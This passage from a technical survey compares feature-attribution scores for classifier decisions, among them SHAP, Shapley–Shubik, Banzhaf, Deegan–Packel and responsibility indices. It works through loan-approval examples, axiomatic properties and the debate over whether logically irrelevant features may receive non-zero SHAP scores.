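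In the paper's example, features 1, 2 and 3 have three, two and three possible values, and any two of the instance's values guarantee its class. Shapley–Shubik gives each feature 1/3. The AxFi scores differ because changing features 1 and 2 produces one adversarial example, changing 1 and 3 produces four, and changing 2 and 3 produces two. The scores are (1/2 + 4/2)/3 = 5/6 for feature 1, (1/2 + 2/2)/3 = 1/2 for feature 2 and (4/2 + 2/2)/3 = 1 for feature 3.

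The score works less well on the loan rule. Each of the rule's three contrastive explanations has one adversarial example, so income and collateral score 1/3 each, and savings and the clean record score 1/6 each. Income ties with collateral even though losing the income alone is enough to change the decision. When all the weights equal 1, as here, the score is weighted FFA computed from contrastive explanations instead of abductive ones.

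Raw counts also depend on how finely the data record each feature. Suppose the lender records collateral in ten grades and accepts only the applicant's grade. Each of the two explanations that involve collateral now has nine adversarial examples, so savings score 3/2 while income still scores only 1/3. In their software, Huang and colleagues replace each count with the proportion of adversarial examples among the inputs that changing the explanation's features can produce. Under the original rule, income then scores 1/6, collateral 1/12, and the other two features 1/24 each. With ten grades, income stays at 1/6 and savings rise only to 3/40.

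### A guarantee on 99% of inputs

The main objection to the sufficiency game is that it gives a set that preserves the decision on 99% of inputs the same value as a set that guarantees nothing. Suppose a lender has 100 branches. One refuses everybody, and the others approve only applicants with an income. An applicant with an income applies at an ordinary branch and gets the loan. If half of all applicants have an income and all branches are equally common, income alone preserves the approval in 99% of cases and the branch alone in 50%. Neither feature is sufficient alone, but the two together are, so each has a Shapley–Shubik score of 1/2. The similarity game gives income 0.4975 and the branch 0.0075.

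Defenders of the game can reply that the tie is correct because the game tests whether features guarantee the decision. "You have an income" does not guarantee approval, and someone who relied on it at the wrong branch would be refused. Where an attacker can choose the input, a gap of 1% may be as dangerous as a gap of 50%. The 99% figure also holds only for a particular distribution of applicants. This is a good reply for safety checks, but a customer who asks what mattered most would still learn little from two equal scores.

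Another reply is to relax the guarantee. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) describes sets that preserve the decision with at least a chosen probability. Ordinary sufficient sets are the case where that probability is 1. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* supports such explanations because strict ones are often too large for people to understand. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) adds that one can instead fix the size of the set and look for the set of that size with the smallest error. If a set were worth 1 whenever it preserved the decision with at least 95% probability, income would score 1 in the branch example and the branch would score 0.

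This moves the sharp boundary from 100% to 95% without removing it, and it makes the scores depend on a distribution again. Adding a feature can also lower a set's worth. With a threshold of 60%, the empty set counts as sufficient for refusing the applicant without an income, since the lender refuses 11/16 of all applicants. Adding collateral to the set lowers the probability of refusal to 1/2, below the threshold, and collateral gets a score of −5/12 although it appears in no abductive explanation.

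AxFi with proportions does not require a threshold. In the branch example, half of the possible income values would reverse the decision, as would one in a hundred of the possible branch values, so income scores 1/4 and the branch scores 1/200. A logically irrelevant feature would still score 0, because it belongs to no contrastive explanation.

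## Which properties a score should satisfy

Most of the objections so far rest on single examples, such as the lender with 100 branches. A more general approach is to list the properties a good score should have and check which scores have them. The list also needs justification, because some plausible properties are incompatible and others restate the idea behind one score.

### The properties and the scores

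Létoffé and colleagues start with efficiency, symmetry, additivity and the dummy-player property, much as Shapley stated them. These four apply to the formula behind a score, and a formula passes only if it has the property under every characteristic function. Four more apply to the finished score:

- Minimal monotonicity: if every abductive explanation that contains feature i also contains feature j, then i scores no higher than j.
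- Independence from class labels: renaming or renumbering the classes, without merging any, changes no score.
- Consistency with logical relevance: a feature has a non-zero score exactly when it is logically relevant.
- Consistency with duality: the score comes out the same whether one computes it from sets that guarantee the decision or from sets whose change can overturn it.

| Score | Efficiency | Symmetry | Additivity | Dummy player | Minimal monotonicity | Class labels | Logical relevance | Duality |
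|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | – |
| Similarity | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | – |
| Shapley–Shubik | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Banzhaf | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Holler–Packel (FFA) | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Deegan–Packel (weighted FFA) | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
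| Responsibility index | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| x-Resp | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The first three rows have the same entries for the first four properties because all three scores use Shapley's formula. Naudot and colleagues later confirmed that Banzhaf's formula has symmetry and the dummy-player property but lacks efficiency, and Huang and colleagues later repeated that SHAP fails minimal monotonicity and consistency with logical relevance. The table and a theorem by Biradar and colleagues use different definitions of symmetry, so the table's "no" entries for that property do not contradict the theorem.

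The case for independence from class labels is strong when the classes have no natural numerical values. In the earlier example with referrals to a manager, recoding one class reversed the SHAP ranking of income and collateral. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé and colleagues prove that the similarity and sufficiency games meet an even stricter requirement, that the scores also stay the same when the analyst merges the classes that the instance does not belong to. For numerical outputs, the result holds only if the tolerance is zero or the analyst rescales it along with the outputs. Otherwise, switching from pounds to pence could make two outputs count as different when they had counted as the same.

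Minimal monotonicity is more debatable. In the example with 100 branches, the only abductive explanation contains both income and the branch, so the property requires them to have equal scores. The similarity game gives income a much higher score than the branch. So does RESP (not in the table), which gives income 1/2 and the branch 1/100. Anyone who thinks income mattered more has to reject the property and therefore cannot criticize SHAP for lacking it.

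Some properties also exclude each other. Naudot and colleagues define counterfactuality, which requires a feature's score to be positive if removing the feature from the full set lowers the set's worth, negative if it raises the worth, and zero if it leaves the worth unchanged. On the loan rule, the full set is worth 1 with or without collateral in both SHAP's game and the sufficiency game, so counterfactuality requires collateral to score 0, but consistency with logical relevance requires a non-zero score. Among the single-feature indices that Naudot and colleagues survey, only the one that removes a feature from the full set and records the loss satisfies counterfactuality in every game. They call their proof of a quantitative version "mostly a sanity check", because the principle describes how that index works. Similarly, scores built from sufficient sets satisfy consistency with logical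 relevance almost automatically.

### Duality on the loan rule

Income ranks first if we count the loan approval's two abductive explanations, but collateral ranks first if we count its three contrastive ones. Létoffé and colleagues use this rule to show that several scores are inconsistent with duality. The table lists the scores of income, collateral, savings and the clean record, in that order. It includes Johnston's index, which splits one unit of credit for each sufficient set equally among the set's critical features.

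| Score | From sets that guarantee approval | From sets that can overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Holler–Packel | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1, 1 |
| Deegan–Packel | 5/6, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Responsibility index | 1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Johnston | 17/6, 3/2, 1/3, 1/3 | 5, 2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 7/12, 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 | 7/12, 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 |
| Banzhaf | 5/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 | 5/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 |

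The responsibility index becomes causal responsibility when computed from the contrastive explanations, so the two scores that share a name are duals of each other. The Johnston index changes in value but ranks the features in the same order, and Létoffé and colleagues leave open whether this ranking is always preserved.

Suppose an applicant has none of the four features and the lender refuses the loan. The lists of abductive and contrastive explanations now swap places. The refusal has the abductive explanations {income}, {collateral, savings} and {collateral, clean record}, because lacking all the features in any one of these sets guarantees it. Holler–Packel therefore ranks collateral first, although the missing income was enough for a refusal by itself. Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf give this applicant the same scores as the one who has all four features. Duality also lets an analyst work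 from whichever kind of explanation is easier to find, which for decision trees is usually the contrastive kind.

A set S of features is sufficient exactly when changing the features outside S cannot overturn the decision. The proof for Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf starts from this fact and pairs up the sets for which a feature is critical.

Suppose feature i is critical for S, so that S is sufficient but S∖{i} is not. Let T consist of i and all the features outside S. Changing the features in T can overturn the decision, because the remaining features, S∖{i}, are not sufficient. Feature i is critical for this, because changing only the features in T∖{i} leaves S fixed, and S is sufficient. Applying the same construction to T gives back S, so the sets for which i is critical to sufficiency correspond one-to-one with the sets for which i is critical to overturning the decision.

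Banzhaf gives every set the same weight, so its two totals are equal. For Shapley–Shubik, T has n − |S| + 1 members, and its weight is

(|T| − 1)! (n − |T|)! / n! = (n − |S|)! (|S| − 1)! / n!

which is the weight of S with the two factorials in the opposite order. Every pair thus contributes equally to both totals.

For collateral, the partner of {income, collateral} is {collateral, savings, clean record}. The partner of {income, collateral, savings} is {collateral, clean record}, and the partner of {income, collateral, clean record} is {collateral, savings}. All six sets have weight 1/12, so collateral scores 1/4 whether we add up the weights of the first three sets or of their partners. Counting only minimal sets breaks the duality because {income, collateral} is minimal but its partner is not.

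The argument extends to SHAP, for which Létoffé and colleagues leave the duality entry blank. Let w(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S), the amount by which the expected output falls if the features in S become unknown. When feature i joins S, w rises by the amount i adds to the coalition N∖(S∪{i}) in the original game. Shapley's formula gives S and N∖(S∪{i}) the same weight, so the SHAP scores are the same whether one measures the gain from learning the values or the loss from forgetting them.

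### Two meanings of monotonicity

Biradar and colleagues proved that if a score computed only from abductive explanations always adds up to 1, it must break monotonicity, symmetry or the null-feature condition. Their proof has two steps, which two new lenders can illustrate.

The first lender requires an income and collateral, so an applicant with all four features has one abductive explanation, {income, collateral}. Savings and the clean record score 0 because they do not appear in it. Income and collateral have equal scores by symmetry, and the scores sum to 1, so each scores 1/2.

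The second lender also approves anyone with savings and a clean record, which adds the explanation {savings, clean record}. Income and collateral are in the same explanations as before, so by monotonicity each still scores 1/2. Savings and the clean record must also score 1/2 each, by comparison with a lender who requires only those two, so the total is now 2 instead of 1.

Yet weighted FFA and Shapley–Shubik scores always add up to 1, and Létoffé and colleagues say both satisfy minimal monotonicity. The results are consistent because the two papers define the term differently. Biradar and colleagues compare one feature's scores across instances and models, while Létoffé and colleagues compare different features within one instance. Weighted FFA puts the features in an acceptable order under both new lenders' rules, but income's score halves from the first to the second.

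Shapley–Shubik scores fall in the same way. The theorem covers them too, since the abductive explanations determine which sets are sufficient. They satisfy another kind of monotonicity across models, which Biradar and colleagues described in 2021. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric index that gives 0 to features that add nothing and never lowers a feature's score unless one of its gains falls. Lundberg and Lee's consistency condition expresses the same idea. Young's condition allows the drop in income's score because adding income to the other three features gained 1 for the first lender but gains nothing for the second, where savings and a clean record already guarantee approval.

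If the scores are meant as shares of the credit for one decision, the drop makes sense, since a new way to get approved makes the old one less critical. But the drop can mislead someone comparing lenders, because income and collateral still guarantee approval. The raw Deegan–Packel index suits that comparison better, though its total varies with the number of explanations.

### Two meanings of symmetry

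Biradar and colleagues define symmetry to mean that renaming the features changes only the names attached to the scores. The Deegan–Packel index plainly has this property. Létoffé and colleagues instead require equal treatment, meaning that for any characteristic function, two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither must have equal scores. They prove that the Deegan–Packel formula does not meet this requirement.

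Their counterexample has two features and a classifier that outputs the first one, so the only abductive explanation is {1}. They choose an unusual game, in which a set is worth 1 if it would become sufficient whichever missing feature was added, and 0 otherwise. The sets {1}, {2} and {1, 2} are therefore worth 1 and the empty set is worth 0, so the two features are interchangeable. But their version of the Deegan–Packel formula adds up gains only over abductive explanations, so it scores feature 1 as 1 and feature 2 as 0.

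Both results are correct. The counterexample takes the worths from one game and the list of sets from another. If the worths and the sets both come from the sufficiency game, two features that add the same amount to every coalition must get equal scores, because swapping their names leaves the sufficient sets, and hence the abductive explanations, unchanged.

Naudot and colleagues distinguish the two properties, and their survey includes a score, the Owen value, that has only one of them. The Owen value applies Shapley's formula first between groups of features chosen in advance and then within each group. Suppose an analyst groups collateral and savings as assets and leaves income and the clean record ungrouped. In the sufficiency game, the Owen values for the loan approval are 1/2 for income, 1/3 for collateral, 1/6 for savings and 0 for the clean record. Savings and the clean record play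 identical roles in the rule, but their scores differ because of the grouping. The clean record is critical only when savings are present without collateral, and it never joins such a coalition because the two assets are either both present or both absent when it joins. Renaming the features still doesn't affect their scores, provided the analyst also renames them in the groups.

### What axioms can establish

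Any list of feature scores satisfies Shapley's axioms relative to some game. For example, suppose savings has a score of 100 and every other feature has a score of 0. These are the Shapley values of the game in which a coalition is worth 100 if it contains savings and 0 otherwise, so they satisfy efficiency, symmetry, additivity and the requirement that dummy players get zero. The axioms therefore support a score only if there is a reason to use the game it comes from.

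For the loan rule, the axioms support the SHAP, Shapley–Shubik and raw Deegan–Packel scores, each in its own game. They also support the unweighted AxFi scores, which are equal for income and collateral.

For games in which every coalition is worth 0 or 1, additivity needs replacing, because the sum of two such games can give a coalition a worth of 2. According to *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* (2019), the Shapley–Shubik index is the only one for such games that has symmetry, efficiency, the null-player property and the transfer property. The transfer property takes two games v and w and compares them with two others, one in which a coalition wins if it wins in either game and one in which it must win in both:

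φ(v) + φ(w) = φ(v or w) + φ(v and w)

These axioms are enough to derive the loan scores without listing critical features. The loan rule is satisfied when either of two simpler rules is, "income and collateral" or "income, savings and a clean record". For income, collateral, savings and a clean record, in that order, the first rule gives scores of 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, and the second gives 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 1/3, so the sums are 5/6, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/3. A coalition satisfies both rules only if it contains all four features, so each feature scores 1/4 in the game that requires both. Subtracting 1/4 from each sum leaves the Shapley–Shubik scores of 7/12, 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12.

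The sums before the subtraction are the raw Deegan–Packel scores. The Deegan–Packel index gives each explanation its own unit of credit, while Shapley–Shubik corrects for the coalition that contains both explanations. The choice between them again depends on whether the scores should divide up each explanation separately or a single guarantee.

*Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) notes that Banzhaf scores also have the transfer property. Dividing them by their total makes them efficient. On the loan rule, this gives 1/2, 3/10, 1/10 and 1/10. The divided scores are still symmetric and zero for null players, but they differ from Shapley–Shubik's, so by the uniqueness theorem they must no longer have the transfer property.

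### Whether efficiency and additivity help a reader

Efficiency makes scores easy to read as shares of a total and assures the reader that they account for all of it. It also rules out a score that gives every feature 0 whatever the model does. But a fixed total can hide information. For example, only the Banzhaf scores showed the difference in redundancy between the three-member committee and the light with three switches.

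Additivity is most useful for SHAP, because the expected output of a sum of models is the sum of their expected outputs. If a model adds three decision trees, each feature's SHAP score is the sum of its scores for the separate trees, and an analyst can see how much each tree contributed. Additivity is less useful for the sufficiency game. Knowing which features guarantee each tree's output is not enough to tell which features guarantee the sign of the total, so additivity there may only relate games that no reader needs to compare.

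Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, any method that is both complete (their word for efficient) and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Their results cover tasks such as describing the model's behaviour near an input, spotting features it should not rely on, and telling people what to change to get a different outcome.

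Suppose, for example, that a model predicts a house's price from its floor area alone. Efficiency requires the area's score to equal the predicted price minus the average price, perhaps £20,000, whether an extra square metre would raise the prediction or lower it.

The theorem shows that such methods can fail, not that they fail on every model. It does not cover scores from the sufficiency game, which are not linear in the model, but those scores are no more useful for answering the question about the extra square metre. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the task first, and find that evaluating the model repeatedly can then outperform many methods that are more complex. The loan applicant can find out whether losing the savings would matter by running the rule once without them, but not from the values 11/192 or 1/12.

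## Whether a logically irrelevant feature may have a non-zero score

Consistency with logical relevance has caused the most dispute of the properties that SHAP scores lack. In a series of papers that began in 2023, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argued that the scores mislead people, because SHAP can give non-zero scores to features that appear in no abductive explanation and zero to features that do. They had first asked how closely the SHAP software approximates the exact scores. They then brought in abductive explanations for comparison and found that the exact scores conflicted with those too.

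### The charge

To find out how often this happens, they checked all 65,536 functions that take four yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no output. They examined each function at all sixteen inputs and treated every input as equally likely. The table compares scores by absolute value.

| Failure | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|
| A logically irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
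| A logically irrelevant feature has a larger score than a logically relevant one | 61.72% |
| A logically relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
| The first and third failures occur in the same instance | 3.96% |
| A logically irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.9% |
| Every logically relevant feature scores zero and every other feature does not | none |

The last two rows come from *Explainability is Not a Game*, a 2023 preprint by Marques-Silva and Huang that was later published in *Communications of the ACM*. The percentages are high partly because a function is counted if a failure occurs in even one of its sixteen instances. The second failure affects 105,184 of the 1,048,576 instances, or 10%.

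The earlier function (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃) produces both the first failure and the third. Suppose a lender has two referees for each applicant but asks only one. If x₁ is 1, the lender asks the referee whose opinion is x₂, and otherwise the one whose opinion is x₃. At (1, 0, 1), the lender asks the unfavourable referee and refuses the loan. The other referee's good opinion, x₃, is logically irrelevant to the refusal, but its SHAP score is 1/8.

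At (1, 1, 1), both referees are favourable and the lender approves. The choice of referee is now logically relevant, because together with x₂ it guarantees approval, yet its score is 0. Learning that the lender asks referee x₂ raises the expected output by 1/4 if one knows only that x₂ is favourable, and lowers it by 1/4 if one knows only that x₃ is favourable. It has no effect if one knows neither or both, so the two changes cancel.

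The fifth failure can occur at a club that admits only people who have a sponsor and submit exactly two of three possible documents. The club rejects an applicant who has a sponsor but submits all three. Submitting all three guarantees rejection, so the sponsor is logically irrelevant. With admission coded as 1, the sponsor scores 0.17 and each document −0.12. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses this function in abstract form and proves that the first five failures also occur in functions with arbitrarily many features.

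### A decisive feature that scores zero

The sixth failure occurs even in the small regression tree used earlier to illustrate tolerances. The tree outputs 1 if x₁ = 1. Otherwise, it outputs −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 alone guarantees an output of exactly 1, so x₂ is logically irrelevant.

The tree's expected output is 3/4 if one knows neither value, 1 if one knows x₁, 5/4 if one knows only x₂, and 1 if one knows both. With two features, Shapley's formula gives each order of learning them a weight of 1/2:

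score of x₁ = ½(1 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 5/4) = 1/8 − 1/8 = 0

score of x₂ = ½(5/4 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4 + 0 = 1/4

Létoffé and colleagues call this result evidently misleading. The score of x₁ is zero because learning x₁ first raises the expected output by 1/4, learning it second lowers it by 1/4, and the two changes cancel.

The exact zero depends on the particular outputs, but the ranking is sturdier. If the tree gave any other output between 1/2 and 3/2 for x₁ = 1, the score of x₁ would move away from zero and still be smaller than the score of x₂. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, work out the scores for every tree of this shape. Let the output be α when x₁ = 1, and otherwise β when x₂ = 1 and γ when x₂ = 0. At (1, 1), the scores are

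½(α − ¾β − ¼γ) for x₁, and (β − γ)/8 for x₂

So x₁ scores zero whenever α is the weighted average ¾β + ¼γ, as with the outputs 3, 4 and 0. The output β counts three times as much as γ because half of the weight goes to the case where x₂ is known to be 1, and the other half goes to the case where x₂ could be either value.

The article in *Communications of the ACM* gives an example in which a small college uses a decision tree to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The tree predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students it predicts 0, except that arts students get 7 if they come from an urban household and 4 if they don't. For an honours student from an urban household who studies science, honours status scores 0, household 1/12 and subject −1/2. A second tree is identical except that the 7 and the 4 become 3 and 2. The same student's scores are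 then 5/18, 1/36 and −2/9. Honours status therefore moves from last place to first by absolute value, although both trees predict 1 for every honours student.

The formula explains this reversal, though the article calls the reason inscrutable. The score for honours status is half the difference between 1 and a weighted average of the predictions for students without honours. That average is 1 in the first tree and 4/9 in the second. It is still a fair criticism that the ranking for an honours student depends on predictions for students without honours. The same problem affects any score that starts from an average over everyone.

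### Models with more values and smooth outputs

One might suspect that the zero is an artefact of small trees whose outputs jump. Létoffé and colleagues therefore construct continuous models with two inputs between 0 and 2. Each model has a parameter α, taken here as positive. Its output is x₁ plus 4α(x₁ − 1) times an amount that depends on both inputs. At x₁ = 1 the second term vanishes, so the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. At the input (1, 1), the expected output is 1 − α with neither value known, 1 with x₁ known, 1 + α with only x₂ known, and 1 with both. The scores are 0 for x₁ and α for x₂. (The paper sets α to 1/4 but prints the expected outputs for α = 1/2.)

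These models are also Lipschitz-continuous, which means that the change in the output is at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Létoffé and colleagues report similar failures in infinitely differentiable models. Smoothness therefore doesn't prevent such failures, although a constructed example doesn't show that they are common among the smooth models people train.

It is not known how common the failures are in general. The 2023 proofs give only very loose lower bounds on the number of affected functions. For the first failure with four features, the bound is about 250 functions, while the full search found 65,320. The failures also occur outside constructed examples. Huang and Marques-Silva tested two published decision trees and five decision diagrams built from public datasets, and found the second failure in 11.5% to 33.3% of the instances they tested.

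### What a defender of SHAP can reply

Létoffé and colleagues quote one defence of SHAP based on its demonstrated effectiveness and the more than 34,000 citations Lundberg and Lee's paper had received by May 2025. They answer, fairly, that popularity does not establish rigour. A better defence starts from what SHAP's proponents said they were measuring. This defence is a reconstruction, because it applies aims stated in 2010 and 2017 to counterexamples that came later.

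SHAP scores divide the difference between the model's output and its average output among the features. A value that usually counts against approval should therefore score below zero, even if another feature settles the case. For the loan applicant who has collateral, savings and a clean record but no income, with approval coded as 1, income scores −83/192, collateral 13/192, and the other two features 5/192 each. The three assets are logically irrelevant to the refusal. But it is true and useful to tell the applicant that their collateral counted in their favour and the missing income outweighed it.

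The same thing happens under any rule in which having an asset never hurts the applicant. If a set of features that guarantees a refusal includes an asset, the set still guarantees the refusal without it, because losing an asset cannot help. So no asset ever appears in an abductive explanation of a refusal. But SHAP gives the asset a positive score if it can help any applicant, provided that the features are independent and every combination of values is possible. In such cases, the first failure in the critics' table is just a score for evidence in favour of approval when the application was refused.

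Their general construction of the first failure also has this form. It combines a strict rule and a more lenient one with a feature that determines which rule applies. If someone fails even under the lenient rule, that feature is logically irrelevant to their refusal. Its score is still above zero, because applying the lenient rule gets some other people accepted and nobody refused.

One of the published decision trees diagnoses meningitis from nine features. For some patients, petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin) alone guarantee a positive diagnosis. Another patient has no petechiae but is still diagnosed with meningitis, because being over five years old guarantees that diagnosis when combined with either living in a rural area or not vomiting. SHAP gives age a score of 0.36, the other two features 0.04 each, and the absence of petechiae −0.14. The absence of petechiae is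 logically irrelevant, and Huang and Marques-Silva count its high rank as a failure. But a doctor might well want to know that the diagnosis was positive even though such a strong sign of meningitis was absent.

This reply works only for readers who pay attention to the signs of the scores. The critics rank features by absolute value, as people often do when they ask what mattered most. This ranking puts the sponsor first among the reasons for the club's rejection and does not show that the sponsor counted in favor of admission.

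The reply also does little to justify scores of zero for decisive features. In the regression tree, x₁ makes no net difference to the expected output, but a reader who sees only its score of 0 cannot tell it from a feature that the tree never uses. The similarity game instead scores features by their effect on whether the output is exactly 1, which gives x₁ a score of 1/2 and x₂ a score of 0. These scores help if the reader cares about exact equality, but they no longer explain why the output is above average.

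### The critics' rejoinder

In the paper with the published trees, Huang and Marques-Silva also answer objections, including that SHAP scores and abductive explanations may measure different things. They respond that a feature can determine a prediction and score 0, while a feature that plays no part in keeping or changing the prediction gets the largest score. They write that they would be mystified if the scores had a meaning under which this was not misleading.

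If a feature's score measures its net movement of the output from the average, a logically irrelevant feature can have a non-zero score, and the two kinds of explanation can both be correct. The objection to such scores is stronger as a point about how people use them. Few people who ask for the most important feature want one that could not have changed the outcome unless something else had already changed it.

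Huang and Marques-Silva also judge SHAP by what its early advocates promised, quoting Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. Whether the counterexamples contradict this depends on what "influence" means, because every logically irrelevant feature with a non-zero score in these examples affects the model's output for some other input. But Huang and Marques-Silva also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's promise that the scores would show every effect a feature has on the model's output. The regression tree is a good counterexample to that promise, because x₁ scores 0 even though changing it alters the output whatever x₂ is.

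Another argument is that a minimal adversarial change never includes a logically irrelevant feature. If an adversarial example changes such a feature, there is always another that leaves it alone and changes only some of the remaining ones. The argument adds little independent support, since the minimal sets of changed features are the contrastive explanations, which contain the same features as the abductive ones.

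The paper also considers replacing SHAP's average with a single baseline input. Huang and Marques-Silva report that baselines produced far more failures than averages did in initial experiments, but they leave the details to later work. The results must depend heavily on the baseline, since comparing the approved loan applicant with one who has nothing gives the scores of the sufficiency game, as noted earlier.

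Huang and Marques-Silva answer the complaint that their examples are artificial by saying that no sound theory can withstand even one counterexample. Their counterexamples do refute the claim that a feature scores zero exactly when it is logically irrelevant, but they all satisfy the theorem that SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output.

### One approval under several scores

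A rule with three features separates the positions further. A lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, and anyone who has savings and no debts:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ ∨ (¬x₂ ∧ x₃)

Let x₁ stand for a guarantor, x₂ for debts and x₃ for savings. The applicant has all three, so the instance is ((1, 1, 1), 1). The guarantor alone is enough for approval. Without the guarantor, the debts would lead to refusal despite the savings. So {guarantor} is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one. The following scores come from direct calculation, with all eight inputs equally likely.

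| Score | Guarantor | Debts | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5/12 | −1/12 | 1/24 |
| Shapley–Shubik (sufficiency game) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RESP, as defined in 2020 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| x-Resp | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Huang and Marques-Silva illustrate the first failure with a mirror image of this rule, x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) at (0, 0, 1). The SHAP scores in their example are the same three numbers with the signs reversed and the last two features swapped.

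With nothing known about the applicant, the expected output is 5/8. Learning about the debts lowers it to 1/2, while learning about the savings raises it to 3/4. If one already knows about the savings, learning about the debts lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2. Once one knows about the guarantor, neither of the other features makes any difference. The debts therefore score −1/8 × 1/3 − 1/4 × 1/6 = −1/12. The savings score 1/8 × 1/3 = 1/24, because they change the expected output only when one knows neither of the other values.

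RESP gives the savings a positive score because of a contingency in which the applicant loses the guarantor and pays off the debts. The lender still approves, but approval now depends on the savings. No smaller contingency has this effect. If the applicant only loses the guarantor, the lender refuses, and if the applicant only pays off the debts, the savings still don't matter because the guarantor remains. The score is therefore (1 − 1/2)/(1 + 2) = 1/6. The debts score 0 because no contingency makes them a reason for approval.

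The minimality condition in x-Resp removes the savings' score of 1/6. Changing all three features reverses the decision, but that set is not minimal because changing the guarantor alone also reverses it. No minimal set of changes includes the savings, so x-Resp gives them a score of zero. The other responsibility score, like SHAP, can give a logically irrelevant feature a score above zero.

SHAP's −1/12 for the debts is easy to defend, since debts can only hurt an applicant under this rule. The positive scores for the savings are harder to justify as explanations of this approval. Savings count only if the applicant has no debts, and this applicant has debts. The savings get a positive score only because SHAP treats the debts as unknown and RESP considers a hypothetical case without them.

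### Three ways for a feature not to matter

Much of the dispute comes from using "does not matter" for three different claims:

- The model ignores the feature: changing it never changes the output, for any input.
- The feature is in no minimal explanation of this decision, which means that it is logically irrelevant.
- The feature has no net effect on the average: its gains and losses in expected output cancel, or there are none.

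If the features are independent, the first claim implies the other two. Neither of those two implies the other. The debts in the last example are logically irrelevant but have a net effect on the average. In the regression tree, x₁ is the only logically relevant feature but has no net effect.

A SHAP score of zero means that the third claim holds. A zero from the sufficiency game, from x-Resp or from the scores that count abductive explanations means that the second holds. RESP matches neither claim, since it gives the savings 1/6 although they are logically irrelevant, and gives x₁ a positive score in the referee example, where SHAP gives 0. All these scores are 0 for a feature that the model's output does not depend on, again assuming independence, but a zero score does not prove that the output does not depend on the feature.

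The separate gains in SHAP's calculation can sometimes prove that a feature is irrelevant. Suppose that all features are independent and yes-or-no, and that learning feature i never changes the expected output, whatever else one already knows. If all the other features are known, changing i therefore makes no difference for this applicant. If one other feature is unknown, the expected effect of i is an average over two inputs. This average is zero, and the effect is zero for the applicant's actual input, so it must be zero for the other input too. Leaving more features unknown, one at a time, extends this to every input, so the model ignores i. Adding the gains into a single score loses this information, because positive and negative gains can cancel.

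Létoffé and colleagues call scores "misleading" in a technical sense if a logically irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score or a relevant one gets zero, and they have proved that SHAP scores can be misleading in this sense. In the everyday sense, a score is misleading if it leads someone to believe something false, which depends on what that person takes the number to mean. Someone who reads −1/12 as "debts made approval less likely than it would otherwise have seemed" believes something true, but a reader who takes the largest score to show what decided the case, or a zero to show that a feature had no effect, may be wrong.

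Létoffé and colleagues also argue that researchers should reassess the most important conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. They could start with conclusions about what determined an individual prediction, which need a separate check. Conclusions about what raised or lowered a prediction relative to the average may still hold despite these counterexamples.

A zero from the sufficiency game can mislead in the same way. Suppose that x₂ in the last example records that an applicant was born abroad, instead of debts. The lender would then refuse some applicants with savings because of where they were born. The sufficiency game gives place of birth a score of 0 for the applicant with a guarantor, which is correct for this approval. But an auditor who took that score to mean that the lender ignores place of birth would miss the discrimination that SHAP's score of −1/12 would reveal.

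## Which inputs count, and what each score costs to compute

The SHAP score of −1/12 for place of birth came from applicants without a guarantor, although this applicant had one. Every score depends on inputs other than the one being explained, but the scores differ in which inputs count and how much. An abductive explanation must hold for every combination of feature values, whereas SHAP and RESP need a probability distribution over inputs. These choices affect both the scores and how long they take to compute.

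### Two distributions from the same records

A lender has records of past customers, not the full population of possible applicants. Bertossi and colleagues compare two simple ways to turn such records into a distribution. The product distribution gives each feature value its frequency in the records but treats the features as independent, so it covers every combination of values, including impossible ones. The empirical distribution uses the records themselves, which preserves the links between features but gives zero probability to any combination the records don't contain.

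Suppose the records hold only two customers, one who had all four features and got the loan, and one who had none and was refused. The table shows three sets of SHAP scores for the applicant who has all four.

| How SHAP fills in unknown features | Income | Collateral | Savings | Clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| product distribution | 83/192 | 27/192 | 11/192 | 11/192 |
| records that match the known features | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
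| any record, matching or not | 7/24 | 1/8 | 1/24 | 1/24 |

Each feature is present in half of the records, so the product distribution makes all sixteen applicants equally likely and gives the same scores as before. In the second row, any one feature identifies the customer, so learning it raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, and all four features share the credit equally. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) calls the version in the second row conditional SHAP and the one in the third row interventional SHAP. The SHAP software's main methods typically compute the interventional version.

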